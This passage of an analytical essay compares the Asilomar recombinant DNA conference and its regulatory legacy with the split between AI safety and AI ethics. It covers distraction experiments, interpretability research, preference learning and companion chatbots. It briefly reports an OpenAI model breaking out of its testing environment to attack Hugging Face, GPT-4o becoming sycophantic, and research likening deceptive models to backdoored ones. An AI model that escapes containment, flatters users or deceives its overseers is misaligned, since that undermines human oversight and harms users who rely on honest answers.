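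Berg organised the conference with David Baltimore, Sydney Brenner, Richard Roblin and Maxine Singer. According to the *Report of the Organizing Committee of the Asilomar Conference* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues), they invited people whom the session chairs had chosen, people doing or considering such research, and experts on its hazards. The 155 participants included 21 from the news media. The National Academy of Sciences sponsored the meeting, and two federal research funders paid for it.

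The committee's report lists "ethical and legal concerns" as one of five subjects, although critics often say that the organisers excluded ethics. The programme, the National Academy of Sciences' *International Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (1975), gave the subject little more than one evening. Three lawyers spoke, mainly about liability, the balancing of risks and how to put guidelines into practice. According to its summary, the first talk would "touch on ethical issues insofar as responsibility is concerned". Nobody was due to discuss whether people should redesign plants, animals or themselves.

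Berg and Singer later confirmed that this choice was "deliberate". They wrote that there was too little time and that it was premature to consider applications that were still so speculative. The conference did not discuss biological weapons either. Three months later, Baltimore (1975) wrote to the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency that the technique could produce new weapons, and asked whether the international ban on biological weapons covered it. He explained that the organisers had been more concerned about public health.

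The historian Susan Wright gives a political explanation in an email quoted in Biosafety Now's *spineless again*. In her view, the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main funder of the research, had already decided to develop voluntary controls, and the conference served to support that decision, so the organisers had to keep out questions about military, industrial and medical uses. The dates fit her account, since NIH had founded its Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee (RAC) in October 1974 and the committee first met the day after the conference ended. But they don't establish anyone's motives, and Baltimore's prompt letter suggests that he was not trying to suppress the question of weapons, although he raised it privately and not in front of the reporters.

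### Matching containment to risk

The *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975) rests on the principle that containment should match the estimated risk "as closely as possible". It sets out four levels of containment and a class of experiments that nobody should yet attempt.

| Level | Example of an experiment | Main precautions |
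|---|---|---|
| Minimal | Joining DNA from bacteria that already exchange genes in nature | Laboratory coats, no eating or smoking, prompt disinfection |
| Low | Putting DNA from a cold-blooded animal into the safest available bacteria | No pipetting by mouth, restricted access, safety cabinets for work that produces aerosols |
| Moderate | Putting DNA from a mammal into weakened bacteria | Gloves, air pressure that keeps microbes in |
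| High | Making a very virulent human pathogen resistant to a useful antibiotic | Air locks, showers on leaving, treatment of waste and exhaust air |
| Deferred | Cloning DNA from the most dangerous pathogens, or toxin genes | None thought sufficient |

Biologists could also weaken the bacteria so that they would die outside the laboratory. In a hypothetical culture of a trillion bacteria, one in a million escapes, so a million get out. If one in 100 of those can survive outside, 10,000 will. If only one in 100 million can, the expected number of survivors is 0.01. Multiplying the two probabilities is valid only if the barriers fail independently. Berg and colleagues insisted that researchers test the weakened strains before relying on them.

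NIH turned the statement into detailed guidelines in June 1976. They were stricter than the Asilomar recommendations, according to the Federal Register's *Guidelines. Recombinant DNA research*. *Development of the National Institutes of Health Guidelines for Recombinant DNA Research* (Talbot, 1983) describes four levels of physical containment, P1 to P4, and three of biological containment, EK1 to EK3. The guidelines prescribed a combination of the two types for each kind of experiment. A P1 laboratory was much like an ordinary hospital laboratory, while scientists in a P4 laboratory worked through gloves fixed into airtight cabinets.

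The RAC advised NIH on these rules and reviewed the most worrying experiments, while a biosafety committee at each university oversaw the rest. The RAC began with 14 members, all scientists, and added a bioethicist and a professor of government in 1976 at its own suggestion. After a revision in December 1978 it had 25 voting members, at least six of whom had to know about subjects such as law, public attitudes or the environment. Anyone could now propose a change to the guidelines. NIH published the proposal at least 30 days before a meeting, the RAC heard public comments and voted, and an official made the final decision. NIH changed the guidelines this way about every three months.

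Most of the changes to the NIH guidelines on recombinant DNA relaxed them. At a workshop in 1977, experts agreed that the laboratory strain of *E. coli* was harmless and that recombinant DNA could not turn it into a pathogen. Donald Fredrickson, the director of NIH, conceded in *A History of the Recombinant DNA Guidelines in the United States* that the molecular biologists who wrote the first version should have consulted other disciplines, especially experts on infection. Their narrow expertise had made the rules too strict, whereas critics of self-regulation usually expect rules that are too lax.

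The guidelines bound only laboratories that took NIH money, although other federal agencies soon adopted them. Members of Congress introduced at least a dozen bills in 1977, some of which would have extended the rules to private companies, but none reached a vote of the full House or Senate. Compliance remained voluntary for companies, but the guidelines had real force for anyone who depended on grants. The Institute of Medicine's *Oversight and Review of Clinical Gene Transfer Protocols* (2014) records that an American investigator carried out the first gene transfer experiments on people in Italy and Israel in 1980. He was later censured for misleading regulators, and NIH stopped funding him.

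### Bioethics on its own path

Scandals in medicine, rather than recombinant DNA, led to the main institutions of American bioethics. In 1972 reporters revealed that government doctors in Tuskegee, Alabama, had observed several hundred Black men with syphilis for decades while withholding treatment. Two years later Congress created the National Commission for the Protection of Human Subjects. The commission's Belmont Report (1979) set out three principles for research on people: researchers should respect a person's decision about taking part, seek benefits that justify the risks, and share the burdens and benefits fairly.

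Committees at hospitals and universities applied these principles to individual studies, but federal regulations of 1981 directed them not to count the possible long-range effects of applying the knowledge gained, such as effects on public policy, among a study's risks. A committee could reject a gene therapy trial that misled patients, but it was not supposed to reject one because gene therapy might change society for the worse.

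The wider question came up again in June 1980, when leaders of Protestant, Jewish and Catholic organisations warned President Carter that nobody was adequately overseeing the ethics of genetic engineering. A presidential commission replied with *Splicing Life* (1982). The report treated the complaint that scientists were "playing God" as a reason for care rather than a ban. It also distinguished treating a patient's own cells from making changes that the patient's children would inherit, and called for broader oversight.

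The RAC took on some of that work by reviewing proposals for human gene therapy. A committee that NIH had founded to deal with dangerous DNA was now discussing consent and the choice of patients. NIH described the committee as a forum for "scientific, ethical, and legal issues", in a text reproduced in NORD's *NIH/Recombinant DNA Program*. The line drawn at Asilomar was therefore not permanent, but neither was the combination of safety and ethics in one committee. NIH's *Recombinant DNA Research* (1996) proposed to abolish the RAC and leave approval of gene therapy to the Food and Drug Administration, which had the legal authority. According to Hammond's *The quiet death of the Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee (RAC)* (2020), the RAC survived with less power until December 2019, when a successor with a different remit first met.

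Ethics gained a secure budget from the Human Genome Project, the publicly funded effort to read all human DNA. James Watson, its first American director, set aside a share of the money for research on the project's ethical, legal and social implications, known as ELSI. The share began at 3% and rose to 5%, which Congress made the legal minimum in 1993. The money funded work on questions such as whether insurers and employers would use genetic tests against people. *CRISPR Democracy* (2015), by Sheila Jasanoff, Benjamin Hurlbut and Krishanu Saha, calls the programme "a defensive move by big biology" and quotes Watson as saying that, without it, people might have taken him for "a closet eugenicist". Watson's motive does not make the research worthless, but the ELSI researchers had no power to change the project.

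The sociologist John Evans argued in *Playing God?* (2002) that bioethics had narrowed. In the 1960s, theologians and scientists debated the ends of human genetic engineering, such as whether people should try to improve the species. By the 1990s, most participants took a few ends for granted, chiefly relieving suffering and respecting individual choice, and asked only whether a technique served them. Evans thought government commissions had encouraged this narrowing. Officials in a country of many faiths needed principles that seemed acceptable to everyone. Professional bioethicists could supply them, and theologians who wanted to debate ends lost influence.

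A defender could reply that a public body should not choose between religions, and that a short list of shared principles is the fairest thing it can offer. Even so, Evans's history suggests that a question can be neglected even when it has its own field. The biologists at Asilomar left the goals of genetic engineering for later discussion, and the profession that took up that discussion gradually left them out as well.

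### Biosecurity after 2001

In 2001, letters containing anthrax killed five people in the United States. That year, Australian scientists reported that, while trying to make mice infertile, they had accidentally created a mousepox virus that killed even vaccinated animals. Governments began to worry that published research could help terrorists. This is the dual-use problem, in which the same work can serve good and hostile purposes.

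A National Research Council committee chaired by the geneticist Gerald Fink addressed the deliberate misuse of research in *Biotechnology Research in an Age of Terrorism* (2004). The Fink report listed seven kinds of experiment that should be reviewed before they began, such as making a vaccine ineffective or a pathogen easier to spread. It proposed that local biosafety committees and the RAC carry out the reviews, which would have extended the system that grew out of Asilomar to a subject the conference had omitted. It also recommended a national advisory board, and the government created the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity in 2004. The government did not require agencies to review dual-use research systematically until 2012.

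A dispute over bird flu prompted that policy. Groups in Rotterdam and Wisconsin had altered the H5N1 virus so that it could spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. In December 2011 the board advised two journals to leave out the details that would let others repeat the work. In March 2012, after the scientists had revised their papers, the board supported publication, and both papers appeared.

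The experiments could meet every containment rule and still pose a security problem, because containment cannot stop someone from misusing a published method. They also raised an ethical question, since an escaped virus could infect people who had never agreed to take the risk. The committees that apply the Belmont principles did not have to consider that question, because they review research on human subjects and these experiments used ferrets.

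### Two judgements of the narrow agenda

Berg (2004), in *Asilomar and recombinant DNA*, defends the agenda by arguing that the scientists faced an urgent question they could answer, namely whether planned experiments were dangerous and how to make them less so. In his view, other issues could wait until they became "imminent and estimable". Lewis (2009) likewise attributes the meeting's success to its focus on the one problem that had to be solved before research could resume. On safety, the results support them. Berg counts hundreds of millions of experiments in 30 years without any documented harm to public health.

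Hurlbut and his co-authors reply that the scientists reduced the question to "the risks that scientists know best" and then expected everyone else to defer to them. The people who would gain most from permissive rules had decided which risks counted. Senator Edward Kennedy complained at the time that the scientists were making public policy "in private". The historian Charles Weiner, whom GMWatch (2025) quotes, objected in terms close to Evans's that the focus was "on the means, not the ends".

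The critics' main evidence is the conflict over genetically modified crops. Farmers plant these crops outdoors on purpose, so rules for keeping organisms in a laboratory are of little use. The Asilomar participants did not consider deliberate release, and Jasanoff and her co-authors see the later boycotts, lawsuits and trade disputes as citizens reopening all the questions the conference had excluded. But most of the disputes came in the 1990s, after regulators and companies had had two decades to consult the public. It is hard to blame one four-day meeting for their failure to do so. *Taking responsibility* (Hurlbut, 2025) makes the broader charge that the lasting harm came from the example Asilomar set, because self-regulation wins scientists autonomy for a while but breeds "reactive distrust".

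A case from Cambridge, Massachusetts, supports both sides. In 1976 the city council halted the riskier recombinant DNA experiments at Harvard and MIT and appointed a review board that included a nurse, a social worker and the owner of a heating oil business. Talbot says none of the members knew anything about the subject beforehand. After more than 75 hours of testimony, they recommended allowing the work under the NIH guidelines, with a few extra restrictions. The board showed that ordinary citizens could handle the question, which undermines any claim that it had to be left to experts, but it also endorsed most of what the experts had decided.

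Berg and his critics agree on more than their tone suggests. He did not think the Asilomar model would work for stem cells, inherited genetic changes or modified crops, because people's values conflict too deeply for a meeting of experts to reach consensus. They still disagree about the 1975 meeting, where Berg thinks scientists could treat the safety of the experiments as a technical question separate from other questions, whereas Hurlbut and his co-authors think that separating it was itself a political decision. They can both be right, because someone had to decide which risks to address first, and the biologists did so largely by themselves, but that does not mean they chose the wrong ones.

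### The wider agenda of 2025

In February 2025 about 300 people from 25 countries, including social scientists, artists and representatives of indigenous organisations, attended an anniversary meeting at Asilomar called The Spirit of Asilomar and the Future of Biotechnology. Making Science Public's *Asilomar 1975 and 2025* (2026) lists its five themes: pathogens and biological weapons, AI and biotechnology, synthetic cells, the use of engineered organisms outside conventional containment, and how to frame biotechnology's future. Weapons and deliberate release, both missing in 1975, had their own sessions.

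The participants produced 27 "entreaties" rather than a joint set of rules, and each entreaty needed the support of about 30 people to be published. Making Science Public contrasts the commitments made in the two meetings' documents. In 1975 the scientists promised to restrict their own work, and NIH could turn that promise into guidelines. The entreaties were requests for other people to act, so they contained no promise for a regulator to enforce.

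This comparison suggests that a broad agenda makes binding rules less likely, which would support Berg. But the scientists of 1975 also wanted to end a moratorium and had a funder waiting to adopt their advice, while those in 2025 had neither incentive. Invitations went out more widely in 2025, but one attendee quoted by GMWatch still thought most of the participants effectively worked in biotechnology.

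### Earlier comparisons with AI

AI researchers were interested in Asilomar before they held a conference there. Katja Grace wrote a case study of it for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in 2015. *The Singularity Controversy, Part I* (2016) reports that Grace found several similarities to concern about AI, including the novelty of the risks and the difficulty of reasoning about them.

In January 2017 the Future of Life Institute held a conference at the same site, where participants drew up the 23 Asilomar AI Principles. Blue and Hogan (2024) compare the two events in *Getting democracy wrong*. Both were invitation-only meetings at which experts wrote the principles and the public had no part in setting the agenda. The biologists stopped work before they met to write rules, whereas the institute published its principles first and called for a pause six years later. Blue and Hogan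 also argue that publicly funded scientists led the first meeting, while people and institutions with financial interests in AI led the second.

The AI principles had a section called "Ethics and Values", and the conference had a session on law, policy and ethics. But Blue and Hogan complain that well-known critics such as Timnit Gebru and Safiya Noble were absent from both the conference and the list of signatories.

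They overstate one contrast when they say the biologists dealt with hazards that experts understood, whereas the AI conference speculated about unknown ones. The biologists' Summary Statement repeatedly stresses ignorance and says the first estimates of risk would be "intuitive". The biologists' advantage was that experiments could soon settle much of what they didn't know.

### Four points of comparison

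Blue and Hogan compare two conferences. Comparing the fields themselves goes beyond their paper, though it uses some of the same history.

In both biology and AI, people who worked on the technology drew up an early safety agenda limited to accidents. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" (2016) came from machine learning researchers, much as the early agenda in biology came from Berg and his colleagues, who worked on DNA. But biology then had a single body, NIH, to which people could take their objections. When the RAC finished its draft in December 1975, Fredrickson, the NIH director, wanted a public hearing, which dismayed the RAC's chairman. AI safety has no such body, so an ethics researcher who objects to a definition must object separately to each company, funder and government that uses it. Scientists also aren't always the ones who narrow the agenda. In 2025, ministers announced that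 Britain's AI Security Institute would not focus on bias, and Hurlbut's complaint about unelected experts does not apply to them.

NIH could enforce its guidelines because most academic biologists needed its money. The companies that build the largest AI models don't depend on research grants, so they are more like the biotechnology firms that the guidelines never bound. They can write themselves rules as detailed as the NIH guidelines, but no funder will cut off a company that breaks them. Legislation could bind these companies as grant conditions bound universities, but the failed bills of 1977 suggest that legislators may lose interest once researchers appear to be regulating themselves.

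**Whether hazards could be contained.** A biologist can breed a bacterium that dies outside the laboratory. AI developers can restrict a model's access to the internet, but the OpenAI model that attacked Hugging Face had broken out of its testing environment, and nobody can recall an open model once people have downloaded it. Most AI products are also meant for release, so a chatbot or a hiring model is more like a modified crop than a laboratory bacterium, and the Asilomar approach had least to offer on crops. Containment would not stop a hiring model from rejecting qualified women, because that harm happens where the company intended the model to be used.

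The genome project's ethics budget was a share of its total budget, so it grew with the project. AI ethics has depended more on foundations, companies and separate research programmes. In 2015 the Future of Life Institute planned a larger share for law, ethics and economics than the genome project's, but only for a single grant competition. Under a 5 percent rule like the genome project's, a company that spent $10 billion on AI research in a year would owe $500 million for ethics, as much as the Humanity AI foundations have pledged over five years. Such a rule would not guarantee independence. If the company chose the grantees, critics could repeat what Jasanoff and her co-authors say about Watson.

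### Where the analogy fails

An analogy can be useful even where the things compared differ. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), which reviews comparisons between AI and nuclear technology, finds that writers often use them for purposes that don't depend on similarity, such as learning what won't work for AI.

The most important difference from biology is timing. Berg and Singer could say in 1975 that ethics should wait because the applications were speculative, while potentially dangerous experiments were about to begin. In AI the order is nearly reversed. By the time the accident agenda appeared in 2016, Latanya Sweeney had already documented discrimination in online advertising, while the dangers safety researchers feared most came from systems that did not exist. Berg's reason for postponing ethics therefore doesn't apply to AI. If anything, his rule of dealing with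 issues as they become "imminent and estimable" would have put discrimination first and superintelligence later.

Safety and ethics are also harder to separate in AI than in biology. A leaking safety cabinet and an unfair choice of patients are different faults that different people can correct. But a single flaw in an AI system can be both a technical failure and an injustice, as Google's photo-labelling error was, so biology's division of labour may work less well in AI.

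The commercial setting also differs, though less than people sometimes suppose. Scientists from companies such as Merck attended in 1975, according to the Los Angeles Review of Books' *If Anything Can Happen, It Certainly Will*, and a patent on gene cloning soon helped start an industry. But academics still led the research. Berg, quoted by Blue and Hogan, warned in 2008 that once corporate scientists dominate a field "it will simply be too late" for this kind of self-regulation. By that standard, it was probably already too late for the most advanced AI when the 2017 conference began.

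Finally, the hazard that most worried the biologists turned out to be much smaller than they had feared. Each revision of the guidelines could therefore make research easier, which gave scientists good reason to support it. If the bacteria had proved dangerous, NIH would have had to tighten the rules on a fast-growing science whose leaders wanted to continue. Asilomar's safety record is good, but it doesn't show whether scientists would have accepted tighter rules.

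## Effects on what gets researched

The biologists at Asilomar left out hostile uses of their research, and systematic review of such uses came only decades later. Dividing AI research between safety and ethics could leave similar gaps, or lead each field to repeat the other's work. But the most common complaint is that attention to a future catastrophe reduces concern for the harm AI already does.

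### What the distraction experiments found

The political scientists Hoes and Gilardi tested this idea on the public in three online experiments, reported in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). They recruited 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. Each participant read five news headlines, with their opening text, about existential threats from AI, its immediate harms or its benefits, except for a control group that read none. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that they would differ in content but not in style.

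Participants in the first study then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes. Those in the second rated how likely the outcomes were within ten years and how large their impact would be, and those in the third rated capability, likelihood and impact.

| What participants rated | Study | Scale | Effect of the existential headlines | Adjusted *P* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1 | 1 to 5 | +0.28 | under 0.01 |
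| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 3 | 1 to 5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | 1 | 1 to 5 | +0.18 | under 0.01 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | 3 | 1 to 5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | 2 | 1 to 10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate harm | 2 | 1 to 10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
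| Impact of immediate harm | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

*P* is the probability of an effect at least this large if the headlines made no difference, and the adjustment accounts for the many hypotheses in each study. The headlines about existential risk made people think AI was more capable of causing a catastrophe. In the first study, they also made people think it was more capable of causing immediate harm, which is the opposite of a distraction effect.

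The only sign of distraction is the second study's fall of 0.42 points, which narrowly missed statistical significance at the usual 0.05 level. The third study, which was larger and had each participant rate more statements, did not reproduce the fall. A rough calculation from its published figures puts the true effect between about −0.2 and +0.4, which would rule out a fall that large. But the third study recruited only Americans, so it provides little evidence about the British half of the second study's participants.

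Nobody seems to have repeated the experiments since, but other research on AI messages fits their results. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that campaigns centred on extinction have not mobilised people for long, and that concern rises more when the subject is jobs, relationships or mental health. If the public pays little attention to extinction, the subject is unlikely to distract people from current harms. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) reports on focus groups in which the most persuasive message began with current problems, such as lost jobs and harm to children, then moved on to the OpenAI model that attacked Hugging Face, and ended with future catastrophes. Focus groups can't show how common a reaction is, but these participants evidently did not find the two kinds of worry incompatible.

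*Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes*, a post on the forum LessWrong, concludes from Hoes and Gilardi's study that the distraction claim "simply is not true". Hoes was more careful, saying in the University of Zurich's announcement only that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of attention to present ones. Her participants read a few headlines once and answered immediately, whereas the critics are complaining about years of news coverage. Participants could also report more worry about every risk at once, because their ratings did not have to add up to a fixed total.

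### Grants, staff and lawmakers' time

Institutions have limited time and money, so a Senate committee that spends a morning on superintelligence can't spend that morning on hiring software. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on human-like AI, accepts that Hoes and Gilardi's result is evidence against distraction in individuals, but says the result does not show what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention.

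Many critics are concerned with institutions. Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, quoted in its *Big Tech Moves Fast, DC Doesn't*, said that "fear-mongering about future AI harms" can distract from what Congress could do now. Her specific complaint about the Senate's early work on AI, however, was about a remedy. She said the work relied too heavily on audits, which many people who worry about present harms also want.

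Evidence about lawmakers is patchy. Leach (2026), in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, analysed six hearings that a Senate subcommittee held on AI in 2023 and 2024, with 21 witnesses and 15 hours of testimony. One hearing was about journalism and another about election deepfakes, both present concerns. The titles of the other four, such as "Principles for Regulation", give little indication of how the senators spent their time. Leach found that most witnesses represented the technology industry, but this does not show whether discussion of extinction drew attention away from present concerns.

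Examples from Congress are mixed. Roll Call's *Downplaying AI's existential risks is a fatal error, some say* (June 2024) reported that a bipartisan Senate report had largely avoided the subject of extinction. The Office of Rep. Min's *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (2026) describes a House roundtable where members raised sexual deepfakes and the leaking of government data, and where the discussion also "took a turn toward the existential". Lawmakers can discuss both kinds of risk, but a few meetings don't show whether attention to one reduces attention to the other.

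Researchers could get better data by coding the recordings of hearings minute by minute and comparing committees before and after the extinction statement of May 2023. *What Washington Says About AGI* has already collected statements by every member of Congress, and these could show whether members who began talking about superintelligence then said less about bias. The best evidence on staffing would be employment records showing who moved from ethics to safety work and whether anyone replaced them.

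Spending on AI safety could displace grants for AI ethics even if a funder's ethics spending rose. Suppose two foundations each gave $10 million to AI ethics in 2022, and one of them then opened a safety programme. By 2025, its ethics grants have grown to $12 million a year, while the other foundation's have grown to $15 million. If the two would otherwise have grown at the same rate, the safety programme reduced ethics grants by $3 million that year. A fair test would need many such pairs, along with the applications that each funder rejected.

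### Two literatures on how models work

The division could also affect research, regardless of budgets, by keeping researchers from reading each other's work. Research on explaining AI is the best-documented example, partly because the word "explain" covers two different tasks. In the hiring case, a rejected applicant might want to know that she would have got an interview if her application had not named a women's college. Ethics researchers have studied explanations of this kind.

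To investigate gender bias in a model that scores applicants, a mechanistic interpretability researcher would look for the part of the network that responds to women's colleges, switch it off, and see whether men's and women's scores converge. *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability* (Kästner and Crook, 2024) argues that mainstream explainable AI examines systems piece by piece and so misses how they work as a whole, which people need to know for safety. The two literatures diverged partly because they answer different questions.

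The clearest evidence of duplicated work comes from a related divide, between two communities that both studied the internal workings of language models. *Mechanistic?* (Saphra and Wiegreffe, 2024) describes one that developed in natural language processing (NLP), the branch of computer science that deals with human language, and another that came largely from AI safety. Neither community was part of AI ethics, so the case shows more about what safety researchers lost by keeping to themselves than about the effects of the divide between safety and ethics.

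Chris Olah, a co-author of the 2016 accidents paper, coined the term "mechanistic interpretability" in 2020 for research on image models. His approach was new in that field, where researchers usually highlighted the pixels that had influenced a result. But when he and others turned to language models in 2021, they were largely continuing what NLP researchers had been doing for about five years. Many newcomers joined because they thought language models might threaten humanity. Until mid-2023 they mostly shared their results on blogs, forums and chat servers, and some argued against publishing at all, in case it helped others build dangerous AI. Many NLP researchers did not know this community existed.

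One result of the divide was that safety researchers repeated arguments NLP researchers had already had. NLP researchers had trained small classifiers, called probes, to detect information such as grammar in a model's internal activity. They learned that, without proper controls, a probe could seem to find more information in random numbers than in a trained model, and that a model may contain information without using it. Safety-led work with probes later met the same criticism. When safety researchers began publishing at conferences, NLP researchers complained that they were "reinventing" NLP's tools.

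Casper made the same complaint from inside AI safety in a February 2023 forum post, *EIS V Blind Spots in AI Safety Interpretability Research*. By 2012 Yoshua Bengio and others were studying "entanglement", in which a network's neurons mix several concepts. Safety researchers later worked on much the same problem under the names "polysemanticity" and "superposition", and at first hardly engaged with the earlier papers. Casper had also heard people advise beginners to start projects instead of reading much of the literature.

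In one of his examples, Casper called detecting a deceptive model almost the same technical problem as detecting a trojan, or backdoor. One commenter disagreed, replying that deception depends on how a model reasons and that a deceptive model may not behave very differently from an honest one. If so, the two problems are different enough to justify separate names.

The communities have since moved closer together. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) describes the clash as productive because it led each side to reconsider its methods and borrow from the other. In the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), Barez, Wu and colleagues, including Saphra, write that scattered groups have increasingly converged under the name "mechanistic interpretability". They also trace the sparse autoencoder, a favourite tool of safety researchers, to decades of earlier work on representing data with a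 few active elements.

The division clearly caused duplicated work here. It is less certain how much it delayed progress, because nobody has estimated what the newcomers would have achieved if they had read more. The newcomers also brought money, students and enthusiasm that the older field had lacked, and Saphra and Wiegreffe credit them with making interpretability popular.

### Whose preferences a model learns

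A commenter on Casper's post saw the same insularity in research on teaching AI systems human values. The history of that research gives more support to specialisation, because the two fields made different contributions.

"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" (2016) had asked how to train a system when people can't check everything it does. In 2017 researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind, including Christiano and Amodei, offered one answer. They showed people pairs of short video clips, asked which was better, and trained a reward model to predict the choices. They then trained a second system to earn high scores from the reward model. With about 900 comparisons, they taught a simulated robot to do a backflip, a task whose goal is hard to write down.

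Such a reward model usually calculates the probability that a person prefers answer A to answer B as 1/(1 + *e*⁻ᵈ), where *d* is A's score minus B's. Suppose 100 people compare two answers to a political question. In one group of 90 people, 60 prefer A and 30 prefer B. In a second group of ten, everyone prefers B. In total 60 people prefer A and 40 prefer B, so *d* is ln(60/40), or about 0.41, and a system that picks the answer with the higher score will always give A.

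If the company had recruited equal numbers from each group, only a third of the raters would have preferred A. The score difference would then be about −0.69, and the system would always answer B. Nobody would have changed their mind, so the company's choice of raters decides the answer. Collecting more comparisons from the same people would make the estimate more precise but wouldn't correct this.

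This problem does not arise with a backflip, because nearly everyone recognises a good one, but it became pressing when companies applied the method to language models. In its 2022 paper on InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, OpenAI reported using about 40 contractors and acknowledged that they did not represent everyone the models would affect.

Ethics researchers had already begun to study the choice of values. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh cite papers from the main ethics conferences, including work from as early as 2018 on encoding values in AI systems and work from 2022 and 2024 on eliciting diverse values. By 2025 AIES was publishing research on "pluralistic alignment", a phrase that combines a safety term with an ethics question.

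How to combine conflicting preferences was a question for AI safety as well as AI ethics. Critch's 2020 survey had rated research on algorithms for group decisions as far more helpful to existential safety than research on learning people's preferences. Economists had studied the question for decades before either field took an interest.

Specialisation probably helped in this case. Safety researchers produced a method that worked, and ethics researchers had reasons to ask who was doing the rating. Earlier contact between the two fields might have given the first chatbots a broader group of raters, but so would a larger budget. OpenAI already knew that its group was narrow.

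### Companion chatbots

Training on people's ratings can also teach a model to flatter them, because raters often prefer answers that agree with them. Safety researchers call this sycophancy. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT, because the update had made the model too flattering. The company said it had given too much weight to users' short-term feedback, and it named emotional over-reliance among the dangers. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh list sycophancy under safety risks and emotional over-reliance under ethics risks, although one can contribute to the other.

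The best-known cases involve Character.AI, a service where people talk to chatbots that play characters. In February 2024 a 14-year-old boy in Florida died by suicide after months of intimate conversations with one of the chatbots. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company and Google that October, alleging that the product's design had made him dependent on it and that it lacked proper safeguards. Other families brought similar cases. In May 2025 a federal judge let most of Garcia's case proceed, and declined at that stage to treat the chatbot's words as protected speech. That November, Character.AI stopped letting users under 18 have open-ended conversations with its chatbots. In January 2026 the company and Google agreed to settle with several families, so no court decided whether the chatbots had caused the deaths.

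Such harm did not fit easily into either research agenda. It involved no attacker or catastrophe, and a chatbot that stayed in character and kept a user talking was doing much of what its makers wanted. It also did not depend on a difference between groups, the usual subject of fairness research. Ideas from both fields still applied. A safety researcher could say that engagement was a poor measure of the user's welfare, just as the amount of dirt collected was a poor measure of how well a robot vacuum cleaned. An ethics researcher could ask why a company was selling imitation friendship to children.

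In 2021 Weidinger and others at DeepMind warned that people might treat human-sounding language models as human and rely on them unsafely. But expert priorities may have worked against research on this danger. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a survey of 272 experts on 24 risks. "Overreliance & unsafe use", a category wider than companion chatbots, ranked eighth among experts' main concerns but 20th for severity. The paper suggests that its severity scale may miss something experts care about, or that people worry more about risks outside their own speciality. Either way, a funder who followed the severity ranking would have left this subject until late.

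Research has grown since the lawsuits began. In 2025, MIT and OpenAI published a four-week trial of 981 people, in which those who used a chatbot more each day also reported more loneliness and emotional dependence. Participants chose how much to use it, so loneliness may have led to heavy use as well as resulted from it. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* concludes that warning users is not enough, because companies' design choices encourage users to treat a chatbot as a person.

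This is the most plausible example of the division causing delay, since each field had part of the explanation and neither treated the whole problem as central. But the evidence is circumstantial. Companies had the private conversations that researchers needed to study, and a single field might also have given the problem low priority. A better test would be to check whether early papers on sycophancy and on emotional reliance cited each other before the first lawsuit.

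### Variety and mutual checks

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh want more joint work on shared problems, but they also see advantages in separation. Communities that work apart can pursue independent ideas that a forced synthesis might dilute. Researchers who stay out of the quarrel may also protect their funding from political polarisation. Casper makes a related point when he urges safety researchers to read more widely so that their bets are less likely to fail together.

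An example with invented numbers shows how much independence between the fields could help. Suppose each field has a 30% chance of noticing a flaw in an AI system. If both use the same methods, they will tend to miss the same flaws, and the chance that anyone notices stays near 30%. If they work independently, it rises to 1 − (0.7 × 0.7) = 51%. But the engineers who could fix the flaw may follow only one of the fields. If they hear about the other's discoveries one time in five, their chance of learning about the flaw is 0.30 + (0.7 × 0.3 × 0.2), or about 34%, so poor communication removes most of the benefit.

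Separate fields can also catch each other's mistakes. Weidinger and her co-authors noted in 2021 that methods for making language models less toxic had biased them against marginalised groups. An engineer who measured only toxicity would have counted those methods as a success. Another 2021 paper, cited by Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, proves that learning is harder when it must be both robust and private than when it must be only one of these. A team that perfects one safeguard may therefore make another harder to achieve, and it will find out sooner if someone else is working on that second safeguard.

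Some problems need both fields from the start. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found only six papers from either field that engage with the other and ask whether individually safe AI systems are also safe together. Safety researchers have pointed out that aligning each system is not enough when many interact, and ethics researchers have pointed out that systems built from the same components may share faults. If a hundred employers use the same hiring model, an applicant it rejects at one company will also be rejected at the other 99.
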